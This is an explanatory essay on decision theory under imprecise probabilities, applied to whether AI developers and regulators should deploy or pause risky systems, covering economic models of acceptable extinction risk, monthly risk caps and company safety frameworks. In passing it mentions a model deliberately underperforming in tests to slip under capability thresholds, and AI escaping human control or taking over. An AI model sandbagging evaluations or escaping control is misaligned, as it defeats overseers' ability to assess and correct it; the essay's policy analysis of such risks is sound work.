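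As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The society should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33 percent total risk of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

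If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost of the first year is already 12 percent of consumption, and the society should not use the AI at all. The break-even annual risk is 10 percent divided by six, or about 1.7 percent. A regulator who knew only that the risk was between 1 and 2 percent a year could not tell from this model whether to use the AI, and would need a rule for choosing within the range.

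In the second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once. The table gives the highest probability of extinction that Jones finds acceptable if the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling. Infinite wealth is then only a little better than rapid growth, and neither justifies much risk for people who already live well. The gains from longer life aren't limited by this ceiling. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model, raises the acceptable risk at γ = 3 from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. A developer's claims about future medicine may therefore need as much scrutiny as its claims about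 safety.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because all future generations would also live longer.

Jones points out that these models, like Bostrom's, treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would want lower cut-offs.

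Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their baseline it raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, but a misaligned system would cause immediate extinction. The highest acceptable probability of that is:

| Risk aversion | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
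|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Raising risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 divides the acceptable risk by about 160 at a discount rate of 3 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, citing estimates of how people behave, but they warn that applying such estimates to human extinction is untested. They also write that a more patient society would accept more risk. This matches their results at a risk aversion of 1, but at 1.5 and 2 the more patient society accepts less.

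With the baseline figures, the social planner discounts the future enough to build an AI that is certain to end humanity, as long as it does so at least 196 years after taking over.

At a risk aversion of 2, Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk is thousands of times lower than Jones's. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner's results in the table correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth no more than death. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. If their baseline used six, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent rather than 0.28 percent.

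That difference would decide the deployment example, where the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.2 to 5 percent. Γ-minimax would favour a pause if the break-even probability were 0.28 percent and deployment if it were 16 percent. It would also favour a pause at Jones's 4.9 percent for γ = 2, but only because the upper end of the range is 0.1 percentage points higher. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that society should tolerate almost no risk is much less secure than it appears from their tables, because few people would value a year of life at 430 years' consumption.

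### A limit on monthly risk

A regulator could set a limit on catastrophe risk directly, without first agreeing on a value for human survival. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes several ideas for slowing American AI development. It rates a legal limit on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1 percent per month, as the best in principle, though hard to carry out.

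The figure comes from a scenario in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outclassing the top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group supposes that this would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce the chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40 percent risk works out at roughly 1 percent per company per month.

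A monthly limit is a limit on the hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened already. Three companies at the limit for 18 months make 54 company-months, so the total probability is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent.

Under this limit, the total probability of catastrophe still depends on how long development takes and how many companies take part. If the companies took 30 months instead of 18, perhaps because the regulation slowed them, the probability would be about 60 percent. Five companies would reach the same figure in 18 months. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, and says the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the average. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formally models monthly ceilings of this kind.

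For comparison, the AI Futures Project cites the American aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failure conditions, one in a billion per flight-hour. The proposed limit of one percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. Over 18 months of continuous operation, a company would reach a total risk of 17 percent at the proposed limit, compared with 0.0013 percent at the aviation limit.

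The forecasters admit that their figure is enormously high. They reached it by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own, given that China might race ahead, not whether the benefits of AI justify a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing had an expected loss of zero in the deployment example, but here holding back further has its own dangers. The limit would still be hard to defend to someone who accepted Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent, since three companies under the limit would together reach that much risk in about three days.

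Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the regulator would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit. Averaging makes this closer to ordinary Bayesian choice than to Γ-minimax, under which a company would have to satisfy the most worried assessor. The group expects companies to pressure the assessors, and thinks a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that METR's existing outside assessments don't include the numerical risk estimates the scheme would require.

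### Thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies' safety policies mostly do not use probabilities. After the Seoul AI summit in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34 percent, for Anthropic, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning.

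The usual alternative to a probability limit is a capability threshold. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are practical because testers can check what a model can do, whereas nobody can directly measure the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

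However, in the three-step example, a capability threshold limits only the first factor, capability. Without a limit on the total probability of catastrophe, the company can't work out how good its safeguards need to be. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the tolerable risk first, then derive capability and safeguard thresholds from it. Ziosi and colleagues point to an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and find that AI companies' emerging practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

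Several companies also judge their risk relative to what competitors have already released. This is partly reasonable, since holding back a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the accepted risk can rise in small steps. Suppose the standard allows each new release to be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one before it. If the first release carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the eighth release after it could carry more than 1 percent.

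These approaches place the burden of proof differently:

- Under a probability limit applied to the upper end of the range, the developer has to rule out the dangerous possibilities, and missing evidence means a pause.
- With a capability threshold, a model that shows no dangerous ability can go ahead, so missing evidence favours deployment, and so does a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards work.
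- When a company compares itself with competitors, it has to show only that its model adds little to the existing danger. Nobody has to show that the existing danger is acceptable.

Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed in 2025 committed companies to very little on pausing. They used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as serious as halting development, and often left unclear who could make or veto the decision. Stelling and colleagues think a company should promise to stop developing or deploying a model if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Flexible wording leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company would do if its tests went badly, though it may be sensible while the science is unsettled.

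Governments have begun to give these documents legal force. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. But companies still write their own frameworks and can include promises that would be hard to violate, such as considering a pause "as appropriate." What counts as a violation also remains legally unclear.

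## The game against Nature and its solution

Pausing has caused no loss in the deployment example so far, so the upper end of the probability range was enough to determine the Γ-minimax choice. When pausing can also cause a loss, each action has its own worst-case probability, and finding the Γ-minimax choice takes some game theory.

Suppose that deploying an unsafe system loses 100, pausing a safe one loses 20, and the other two combinations lose nothing. The evidence puts the probability p that the system is unsafe between 5 and 40 percent. Deploying has an expected loss of 100p, which is highest at 40 percent. Pausing has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), which is highest at 5 percent. A developer who must take one action or the other should pause under Γ-minimax, because 19 is less than 40. But choosing at random, with a 1/6 chance of deploying, does better still:

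| Choice | Expected loss at 5% | At 16.7% | At 40% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 5 | 16.7 | 40 | 40 |
| Pause | 19 | 16.7 | 12 | 19 |
| Deploy with probability 1/6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

### How the game works

Grünwald and Dawid treat problems like this as a zero-sum game. Nature picks a distribution P from Γ while the decision maker picks an action a, and the decision maker's expected loss L(P, a) is Nature's gain. The decision maker may also pick a mixed action, which is a lottery over actions. Its expected loss is the average of those actions' expected losses, weighted by their probabilities in the lottery. Treating Nature as an opponent is a convenient way to find the worst case and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

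The upper value of the game is the lowest expected loss that the decision maker can guarantee:

upper value = min over a of max over P in Γ of L(P, a)

An action that achieves it is minimax. The lower value is the expected loss that Nature can force on a decision maker who knows which distribution Nature picked:

lower value = max over P in Γ of min over a of L(P, a)

A distribution that achieves the lower value is called maximin, or least favourable. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, since knowing P cannot make the decision maker worse off. In the example, the lower value is 16.7, and the upper value is 19 without mixed actions and 16.7 with them. When the lower and upper values are equal, that number is called the value of the game.

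A saddle point is an action and a distribution such that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The 1/6 lottery and a probability of 1/6 form a saddle point. The developer cannot do better by switching because every action loses 16.7 at that probability, and Nature cannot because the lottery loses 16.7 at every probability. *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) notes that Nash equilibrium generalises the saddle point to games in which one player's loss need not be the other's gain.

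The figure of 1/6 comes from writing out the expected loss of deploying with probability w:

20(1 − w) + p(120w − 20)

When w = 1/6, the expected loss does not depend on the unknown p. An action with the same expected loss under every distribution in the set is called an equalizer rule.

An action can lose the same amount at every probability in the range and still be a poor choice. If the range were 5 to 10 percent, the same lottery would lose 16.7 throughout, while deploying outright would lose at most 10. An equalizer rule is Γ-minimax if it is also a best reply to some distribution in the set, but this lottery is a best reply only to a probability of 1/6, which is outside that range.

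### When a solution exists

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. Grünwald and Dawid's version applies to finitely many states and bounded losses. If Γ is convex and closed, the upper and lower values are equal and some distribution in Γ is least favourable.

A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The interval from 5 to 40 percent is convex, but a set containing only two rival estimates, 5 percent and 40 percent, is not. With only those two estimates, the lottery still guarantees a loss of at most 16.7, because the worst case was already at an end of the interval. The lower value, however, falls to 12, because a developer who knew that the probability was 5 percent would deploy and lose 5, while one who knew that it was 40 percent would pause and lose 12. Since 12 is less than 16.7, the game has no saddle point. Including the values between the estimates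 restores the saddle point without changing the minimax choice, so the decision maker loses nothing by assuming a convex set here.

A closed set includes its boundary. If the range ran from 5 percent up to, but not including, 10 percent, deploying would still be minimax, but no probability in the range would be least favourable, because the expected loss would approach 10 without reaching it. Similarly, if every extra month of pausing lowered the worst expected loss a little more, no length of pause would be best. This cannot happen when the list of actions is finite.

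Mixed actions matter because they make the decision maker's options convex too. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side and loses otherwise. If that player commits to a side, the worst case is a certain loss, but choosing by a fair coin toss raises the worst-case average payoff to zero. *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* proves more generally that, for any ambiguity-averse measure of risk that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which some lottery beats every fixed decision.

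### Generalized entropy and the main theorem

Computing the lower value starts with finding the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve under each distribution. Grünwald and Dawid call this the generalized entropy of the distribution:

H(P) = min over a of L(P, a)

An action that achieves the minimum is a Bayes act against P. Lotteries cannot lower H, because an average of several losses is never below the smallest of them.

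In the two-sided example, H is the smaller of 100p and 20(1 − p). It rises to 16.7 at p = 1/6 and then falls. At each probability, H is the lowest expected loss the developer can achieve in this particular decision. Other loss functions give other familiar measures of uncertainty. When the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, H is the variance. When the task is to guess which outcome will occur and a wrong guess has a loss of 1, H is one minus the probability of the most likely outcome.

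The main theorem assumes that the game has a saddle point, made up of a distribution P* and an action a*, with expected loss H*. It connects the distribution with the highest H to the Γ-minimax action.

1. No action does better than a* under P*, so a* is a Bayes act against P*, and H(P*) = H*.
2. For any other P in Γ, H(P) is at most L(P, a*), because a* is one of the available actions. L(P, a*) is in turn at most H*, because Nature gains nothing by moving away from P*. So P* has the highest generalized entropy in Γ.
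3. For any other action a, the worst expected loss is at least L(P*, a), which is at least H*. The worst expected loss of a* is exactly H*, so a* is Γ-minimax.

One can therefore look for the distribution with the highest H, and then look for the Γ-minimax action among its Bayes acts.

Under the maximum entropy principle, someone who knows only that a distribution lies in some set adopts the member with the highest Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory. The theorem supports this principle only for decisions whose losses match that measure. Between 5 and 40 percent, Shannon entropy is highest at 40 percent, the value closest to even odds. A developer who adopted 40 percent would pause and risk an expected loss as high as 19, whereas the lottery guarantees an expected loss of 16.7.

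### The logarithmic case

Shannon entropy is the right measure for a forecaster who assigns a probability to every outcome and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the one that occurs. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 if that outcome was given a probability of one half and 3 if it was given one eighth.

Suppose a safety team grades incidents 0, 1 or 2 and knows only that the average grade is 4/7. Γ then contains every distribution with that average. The one with the highest Shannon entropy gives the three grades probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Because the probability halves with each grade, the forecaster's loss rises by exactly 1 each time:

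loss = 0.81 + grade

The expected loss is 0.81 plus the average grade, or 1.38. Every distribution in Γ has the same average grade, so the forecast is an equalizer rule.

Grünwald and Dawid's proof follows from this. This forecast has an expected loss of 1.38 under every other distribution in Γ. A distribution's entropy is at most the expected loss of any forecast under it, so none of them has an entropy above 1.38. Under logarithmic loss, the best forecast is always the true distribution, so any other forecast would have an expected loss above 1.38 if the grades followed the maximum-entropy distribution. Its worst case is therefore above 1.38, which makes the maximum-entropy forecast Γ-minimax.

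The rule protects against the losses that a more confident forecast risks. For example, probabilities of 5/7, 0 and 2/7 also fit the known average, and their entropy is only 0.86. If they were correct, the forecaster would expect to lose less. But a single incident of grade 1 would make the loss infinite, because the forecast gave it a probability of 0.

### The least favourable distribution is not a belief

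In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility under some prior. In the two-sided example, the developer acts as if the probability of catastrophe were 1/6.

Lim and Park point out that a least favourable prior depends on the decision problem and the available choices, whereas a Bayesian's prior comes before any particular decision. The least favourable probability should therefore not be read as the developer's opinion. If the loss from pausing a safe system rose from 20 to 50, this probability would go from 1/6 to 1/3, although nobody had learned anything about the system. A Bayesian who believed in 1/6 would also have no reason to choose by lottery, since deploying and pausing would be equally good.

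### Several worst distributions, several best replies

In the original example, where the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.2 to 5 percent, H is negative below the break-even probability of 1 percent because deploying is better there. From 1 percent up, pausing is better and H is zero, so every probability from 1 to 5 percent maximises H.

An analyst who picks 2 or 5 percent gets the correct answer, because pausing is then the only Bayes act. At exactly 1 percent, deploying, pausing and every lottery between them are Bayes acts, all with an expected loss of zero. But deploying has an expected loss of 40 if the probability is really 5 percent, and a lottery that deploys with probability w has an expected loss of up to 40w, so only pausing guarantees an expected loss of zero.

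Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic describe the Γ-minimax choice as the action that is optimal against the least favourable prior. This is true but incomplete, because at 1 percent deploying is also optimal against that prior. Grünwald and Dawid give a simpler case in which someone guesses the result of a coin toss without knowing anything about the coin's bias. The least favourable coin is fair, and every way of guessing is optimal against it, but only guessing at random with equal chances is minimax. They note that finding the worst distribution is no help at all in this case.

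After finding a Bayes act against the worst distribution, the analyst must check its expected loss under every other distribution in Γ. The analyst can skip this check under logarithmic loss, because each distribution then has only one best forecast.

The original example never calls for a lottery because the Γ-minimax choice depends on more than the gap between the two actions in each state, which is a little uncomfortable. If we subtract 20 from both losses in the safe state of the two-sided example, deploying gains 20 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, while pausing gives zero either way. A Bayesian would make the same choice as before, because the gap in each state is unchanged. But the Γ-minimax choice switches from the lottery to an outright pause, because pausing guarantees zero while the lottery could now lose 4.7.

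The developer therefore has to decide whether to count a forgone benefit as a loss or as zero. If leaving the system unused leaves the world as it was, zero describes the outcome better, and the 20 is an opportunity cost. In Lim and Park's general form of the game, minimax regret differs from minimax loss only by a term that depends on the state alone. That term affects Nature's choice but not the best reply to a given distribution.

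### A lottery over a single deployment

A regulator could carry out the 1/6 lottery by drawing from an urn with one ball marked "deploy" and five marked "pause". The draw would be hard to defend in public, though a Bayesian who accepts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe also takes a gamble that nobody can repeat.

A more technical objection is that the guarantee of 16.7 holds only before the draw. Afterwards, the regulator faces an expected loss of up to 40 if the ball is marked "deploy" and up to 19 if it is marked "pause". Both are worse than 16.7, so after either draw the regulator would want to put the ball back and draw again.

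Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe the same difficulty in a version of Ellsberg's bets. A bet on drawing white from one urn wins with a known probability of 49 percent. A second urn holds green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. In 1961 Howard Raiffa pointed out that a bettor can toss a fair coin to choose between green and yellow. This wins half the time whatever the proportions, a better chance than the bet on white. But once the coin lands, the bettor holds an ambiguous bet on one colour, and someone who dislikes ambiguity will want to toss again.

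The experiment tested whether a binding coin toss changes what people do. Some subjects could choose a toss that the experimenters would carry out after drawing the balls. Of these subjects, 26 percent of those who saw only the standard instructions chose the toss, compared with 55 percent of those who first watched two videos. One video explained Raiffa's argument, and the other stressed that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Among subjects without this option, bets on white rose from 45 to 58 percent after the same videos, though the groups were small and the rise could be chance. A regulator who wanted the benefit of a lottery would similarly need a procedure that nobody could reopen after the draw.

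### If Nature moves after the draw

Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that the timing of a lottery determines whether it hedges. One way to evaluate the 1/6 lottery is to average the losses first and then take the worst probability, which gives 16.7. This treats Nature as choosing before the draw, or at least without seeing the result. If Nature chooses after seeing the result, each action meets its own worst probability:

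(1/6) × 40 + (5/6) × 19 = 22.5

That is worse than the 19 from pausing outright, and every increase in the chance of deploying makes it worse still.

Saito's model takes a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weight δ on the first. In the two-sided example, a lottery that deploys with a small probability w then scores

19 + (21 − 35δ)w

The lottery is better than an outright pause only if the weight δ is above 0.6, and people seem to differ in this weight. Saito cites an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which 35 subjects liked randomisation after the state was settled. Of these, 17 were indifferent to randomisation before the state was settled, and the rest were split between liking and disliking it.

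Akita and Nakamura (2025) go further in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* and model people who dislike an early lottery. Someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing could toss a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. Whichever city the coin picks, the bet is still ambiguous, and the bettor now has to think about two unfamiliar temperatures instead of one. A lottery between deploying and pausing would have the same drawback if the danger of pausing came from a rival's system, because the regulator would then have to worry about the safety of both systems.

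For AI, the order of moves is partly a factual matter. Training fixes the system's weights before the draw, but attackers and users act after it, when they can see whether the system is on the market. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models this mixed order, with Nature selecting a set of priors before the decision maker moves and a prior from that set afterwards.

Suppose training has put the probability that the system is unsafe either between 5 and 15 percent or between 30 and 40 percent, and later events determine where in that band it falls. Deploying loses up to 15 in the lower band and 40 in the upper, while pausing loses up to 19 and 14. The best lottery still deploys with probability 1/6, but its worst-case expected loss is 18.3, compared with 19 for an outright pause, so most of the improvement over pausing is lost.

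### Partial deployment

A developer could avoid the lottery by releasing the system to a sixth of its users. If both harm and benefit were proportional to the number of users, the loss would be 16.7 whether or not the system was safe. With no draw, nobody would want to repeat one, and the order of moves would not matter.

Proportional harm is plausible for something like bad medical advice, where each user adds about the same amount of damage, but much less plausible for a catastrophe. A system that can escape human control might do so from a single data centre, and one thief could steal a model. If a release to a sixth of users carried the whole danger, its worst expected loss would be 50, higher than the 40 from full deployment, because the developer would take the full risk and give up most of the benefit.

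In this example, a release to a sixth of users is better than a pause only if it carries less than 22.5 percent of the danger of a full release. If close monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the system cut that share to 5 percent, the worst expected loss would be 16.1, slightly lower than the lottery's. The case for a staged release therefore depends on evidence about how danger grows with scale, which the minimax theorem cannot provide.

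### Computing larger problems

A problem with two states and two actions can be solved by hand, but a realistic one might have dozens of possible failures and hundreds of combinations of release dates and safeguards. When the decision maker has a finite list of options and rules out lotteries, the algorithms in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) keep an upper and a lower bound on the worst case of each option, tighten the bounds step by step, and discard options whose worst case can no longer be the best.

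Lotteries turn the search into a convex optimisation problem, in which any local minimum is also the global one. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues solve it approximately with the Hedge algorithm:

1. Give every action the same weight.
2. Find the distribution that is worst for the current lottery.
3. Cut the weight of each action according to its loss under that distribution, so that actions with high losses shrink most.
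4. Repeat, and at the end take the average of all the lotteries along the way.

In the two-sided example, the first lottery is fifty-fifty, and its worst probability is 40 percent. At that probability, deploying loses 40 and pausing loses 12, so the weight on deploying falls. Once that weight is below 1/6, the worst probability switches to 5 percent, where pausing loses more, and the weight rises again. The average weight on deploying settles near 1/6.

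If losses lie between 0 and M and there are I actions, the algorithm comes within ε of the minimax value after at most

2M² ln(I) / ε²

rounds, rounded up. With M = 40 and two actions, coming within 1 of the minimax value takes about 2,200 rounds. With 1,000 actions it takes about 22,000, so long lists of options are affordable. Precision costs more, since halving ε quadruples the number of rounds.

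Step 2 is usually the hard part. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) describes Γ by a finite list of inequalities, such as a cap on the probability that some quantity falls in a given interval. A developer could similarly cap the probability of each kind of failure, but a computer would still have to search every prior the caps allow. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that minimax problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them quickly. Some researchers train two neural networks against each other, one for the decision maker and one for Nature, but the solution they reach may be only locally minimax.

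An incomplete search makes the result look safer than it is. In the two-sided example, a program that never tried a probability above 10 percent would recommend deploying and report a worst expected loss of 10, when the true figure is 40.

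## Other decision rules for the same range

In the original deployment example, where the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.2 and 5 percent, Γ-minimax recommends a pause based only on the upper end. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed rules that take both ends into account, and others that leave the choice between deploying and pausing open. Some also need information that the range doesn't provide, such as how plausible each probability in it is.

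### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage discussed the minimax regret rule in 1951. The regret of an action is its expected loss minus that of the best available action under the same distribution. The rule is to pick the action whose highest regret across the range is lowest.

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 percent, pausing has a regret of 8, because deploying would have gained 8. If it is 5 percent, deploying has a regret of 40. Each action has no regret at the other end of the range, so these are the maximum regrets. Pausing has the lower maximum, so someone who must take one action or the other should pause under the minimax regret rule.

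For a range from a to b, the highest regret is 1,000(b − p*) for deploying and 1,000(p* − a) for pausing. Deploying has the lower figure when

(a + b)/2 < p*

The midpoint of the range is 2.6 percent, well above the break-even probability of 1 percent. If better safeguards brought the upper end down to 1.5 percent, the midpoint would be 0.85 percent and minimax regret would favour deployment, while Γ-minimax would still favour a pause. Evidence that lowers the bottom of the range can also change the decision under minimax regret, but not under Γ-minimax.

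A lottery does better than either action. The highest regret is lowest when the weight on deploying is

(p* − a)/(b − a) = 0.8/4.8 = 1/6

which gives a regret of 6.7 at both ends. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study choices such as whether to adopt a new policy on the evidence of a trial whose subjects may differ from the target population. They use regret partly because earlier researchers found that minimax loss gives trivial recommendations in such problems. When the data leave it unclear which option is better and the policymaker can randomise, the choice that minimises expected regret after seeing the data is unique, and it is a lottery.

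They measure regret against someone who knows whether the system is safe, not just the probability of catastrophe. Deploying an unsafe system then has a regret of 990 and pausing a safe one has a regret of 10, so the highest expected regret is 49.5 for deploying and 9.98 for pausing. Without a lottery, the recommendation is still to pause, but the best lottery now deploys with a probability of only 1 percent. A regulator who uses regret therefore has to specify how much the person in the comparison knows.

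An extra option can reverse a regret ranking even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the developer also has a larger model that is worth 60 if all goes well but is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe:

| Option | Expected loss at 0.2% | Expected loss at 5% | Highest regret without the larger model | Highest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 8 | 49.5 |
| Deploy the original model | −8 | 40 | 40 | 41.5 |
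| Deploy the larger model | −49.5 | 202.5 | – | 202.5 |

The larger model is by far the worst choice, yet adding it to the options changes minimax regret's recommendation from pausing to deploying the original model. A developer could exploit this by submitting a reckless proposal alongside the one it wants approved. Defenders of minimax regret can reply that pausing really does give up more when the larger model is available, 49.5 instead of 8 if the optimistic figure is right. That reply depends on the larger model having been a serious option. Under Γ-minimax, the worst case for pausing stays at zero whatever else the developer proposes.

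### Hurwicz's weight on pessimism

Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each action by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. With a weight α on the worst case, the score is

α × (highest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected loss)

Deploying scores 48α − 8 and pausing scores zero, so the rule selects deployment if α is below 1/6. Equivalently, it selects deployment if αb + (1 − α)a is below p*. At α = 1 the rule is Γ-minimax. At α = 1/2 it uses the midpoint of the range. With only two states and two actions, it then makes the same pure choice as minimax regret.

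Hurwicz's rule appeals to people who find Γ-minimax too pessimistic but don't want to say how likely each end of the range is. Its weakness is that evidence about the system can't help anyone choose α. A developer with an α of 0.1 and a regulator with an α of 0.3 could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about releasing it.

The same weight α can also imply a different probability that the system is unsafe for each action, so choosing α is not equivalent to choosing a single probability. In the two-sided example, where pausing a safe system loses 20 and the range runs from 5 to 40 percent, an α of 1/4 gives both actions a score of 13.75. That score equals the expected loss from deploying if the probability is 13.75 percent, but the expected loss from pausing if it is 31.25 percent. The probabilities differ because deploying has its worst case at the top of the range and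 pausing has its worst case at the bottom.

### Rules that leave the choice open

Other rules can allow more than one action when the evidence does not settle the choice. Under E-admissibility, the decision maker may choose any action that has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the admissible set. Under maximality, they may choose any action unless some single alternative has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. In the deployment example, both rules allow either action, because deploying is better when the probability of catastrophe is below 1 percent and pausing is better when it is above 1 percent.

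Maximality and E-admissibility can give different results once there are three options. Suppose a limited release brings a fifth of the benefit of a full one (2 instead of 10) but half the loss if the system is unsafe (495 instead of 990). The limited release is better than pausing when the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.4 percent, and better than a full release when it is above about 1.6 percent. Maximality allows the limited release because neither pausing nor a full release is better throughout the range. E-admissibility rules it out because at least one of them is better at every probability.

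Tossing a coin to choose between pausing and a full release gives an expected loss about 3 lower than the limited release does at every probability in the range. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action is not optimal under any probability in the set, some lottery beats it, as a judge comments in Aldred (2026), *Results cluelessness critiques competition*. Anyone willing to randomise therefore has a reason to prefer E-admissibility.

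In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen nevertheless defends maximality. He asks whether a donor who wants only to do the most good must prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives affects population size, economic growth and perhaps, very slightly, the risk of human extinction. These long-run effects could outweigh the direct ones, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. If the wish charity has the higher expected value under some but not all admissible distributions, a donor who follows maximality may give to either.

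Mogensen's case rests on faults in all the alternatives. Γ-minimax seems too restrictive, since rationality may allow people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct but surely does not require it. The problem with E-admissibility is that its verdict on the limited release doesn't come from comparing options in pairs. It would allow the limited release if the only other option were to pause, or if the only other option were a full release, but it forbids the limited release when both alternatives are available.

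Mogensen also uses Ellsberg's urn example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black supports both strict preferences. Mogensen argues that maximality allows this pattern and E-admissibility does not, which counts in favour of maximality if the pattern is reasonable.

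Maximality has its own drawback, which the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out. Suppose the probability of some event is between 10 and 80 percent. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees $5. Yet each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range, so maximality lets a person decline the first and then the second, giving up the guaranteed $5. A Γ-minimax decision maker who thinks ahead would take both, because accepting the first makes it safe to accept the second.

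Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga did not fully establish the case against imprecise probabilities. A comment on *Winning isn't enough* describes another response, which is to apply maximality to whole plans. Declining both bets is $5 worse than taking both, whatever the probability, so maximality over plans excludes it. The comment also suggests that it is harder to argue that all plans are equally permissible than that all single acts are, because there are so many possible plans.

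### Whether to work for a pause

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni draws a stronger conclusion than Mogensen. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no basis for expecting this of either action.
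3. Our understanding is that coarse, because we have not thought of some of the possible outcomes and have only a vague idea of the rest.

Impartial altruism therefore gives no overall justification for preferring one action to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide a choice.

*From cluelessness to clarity with a different question* applies DiGiovanni's rule to pausing AI. A pause looks better in some scenarios and worse in others, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. For example, suppose campaigning for a pause has a 45 to 65 percent chance of lowering existential risk, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. Campaigning for a pause is best at 65 percent but campaigning against one is best at 45 percent, so maximality allows a person to support a pause, oppose it or do neither.

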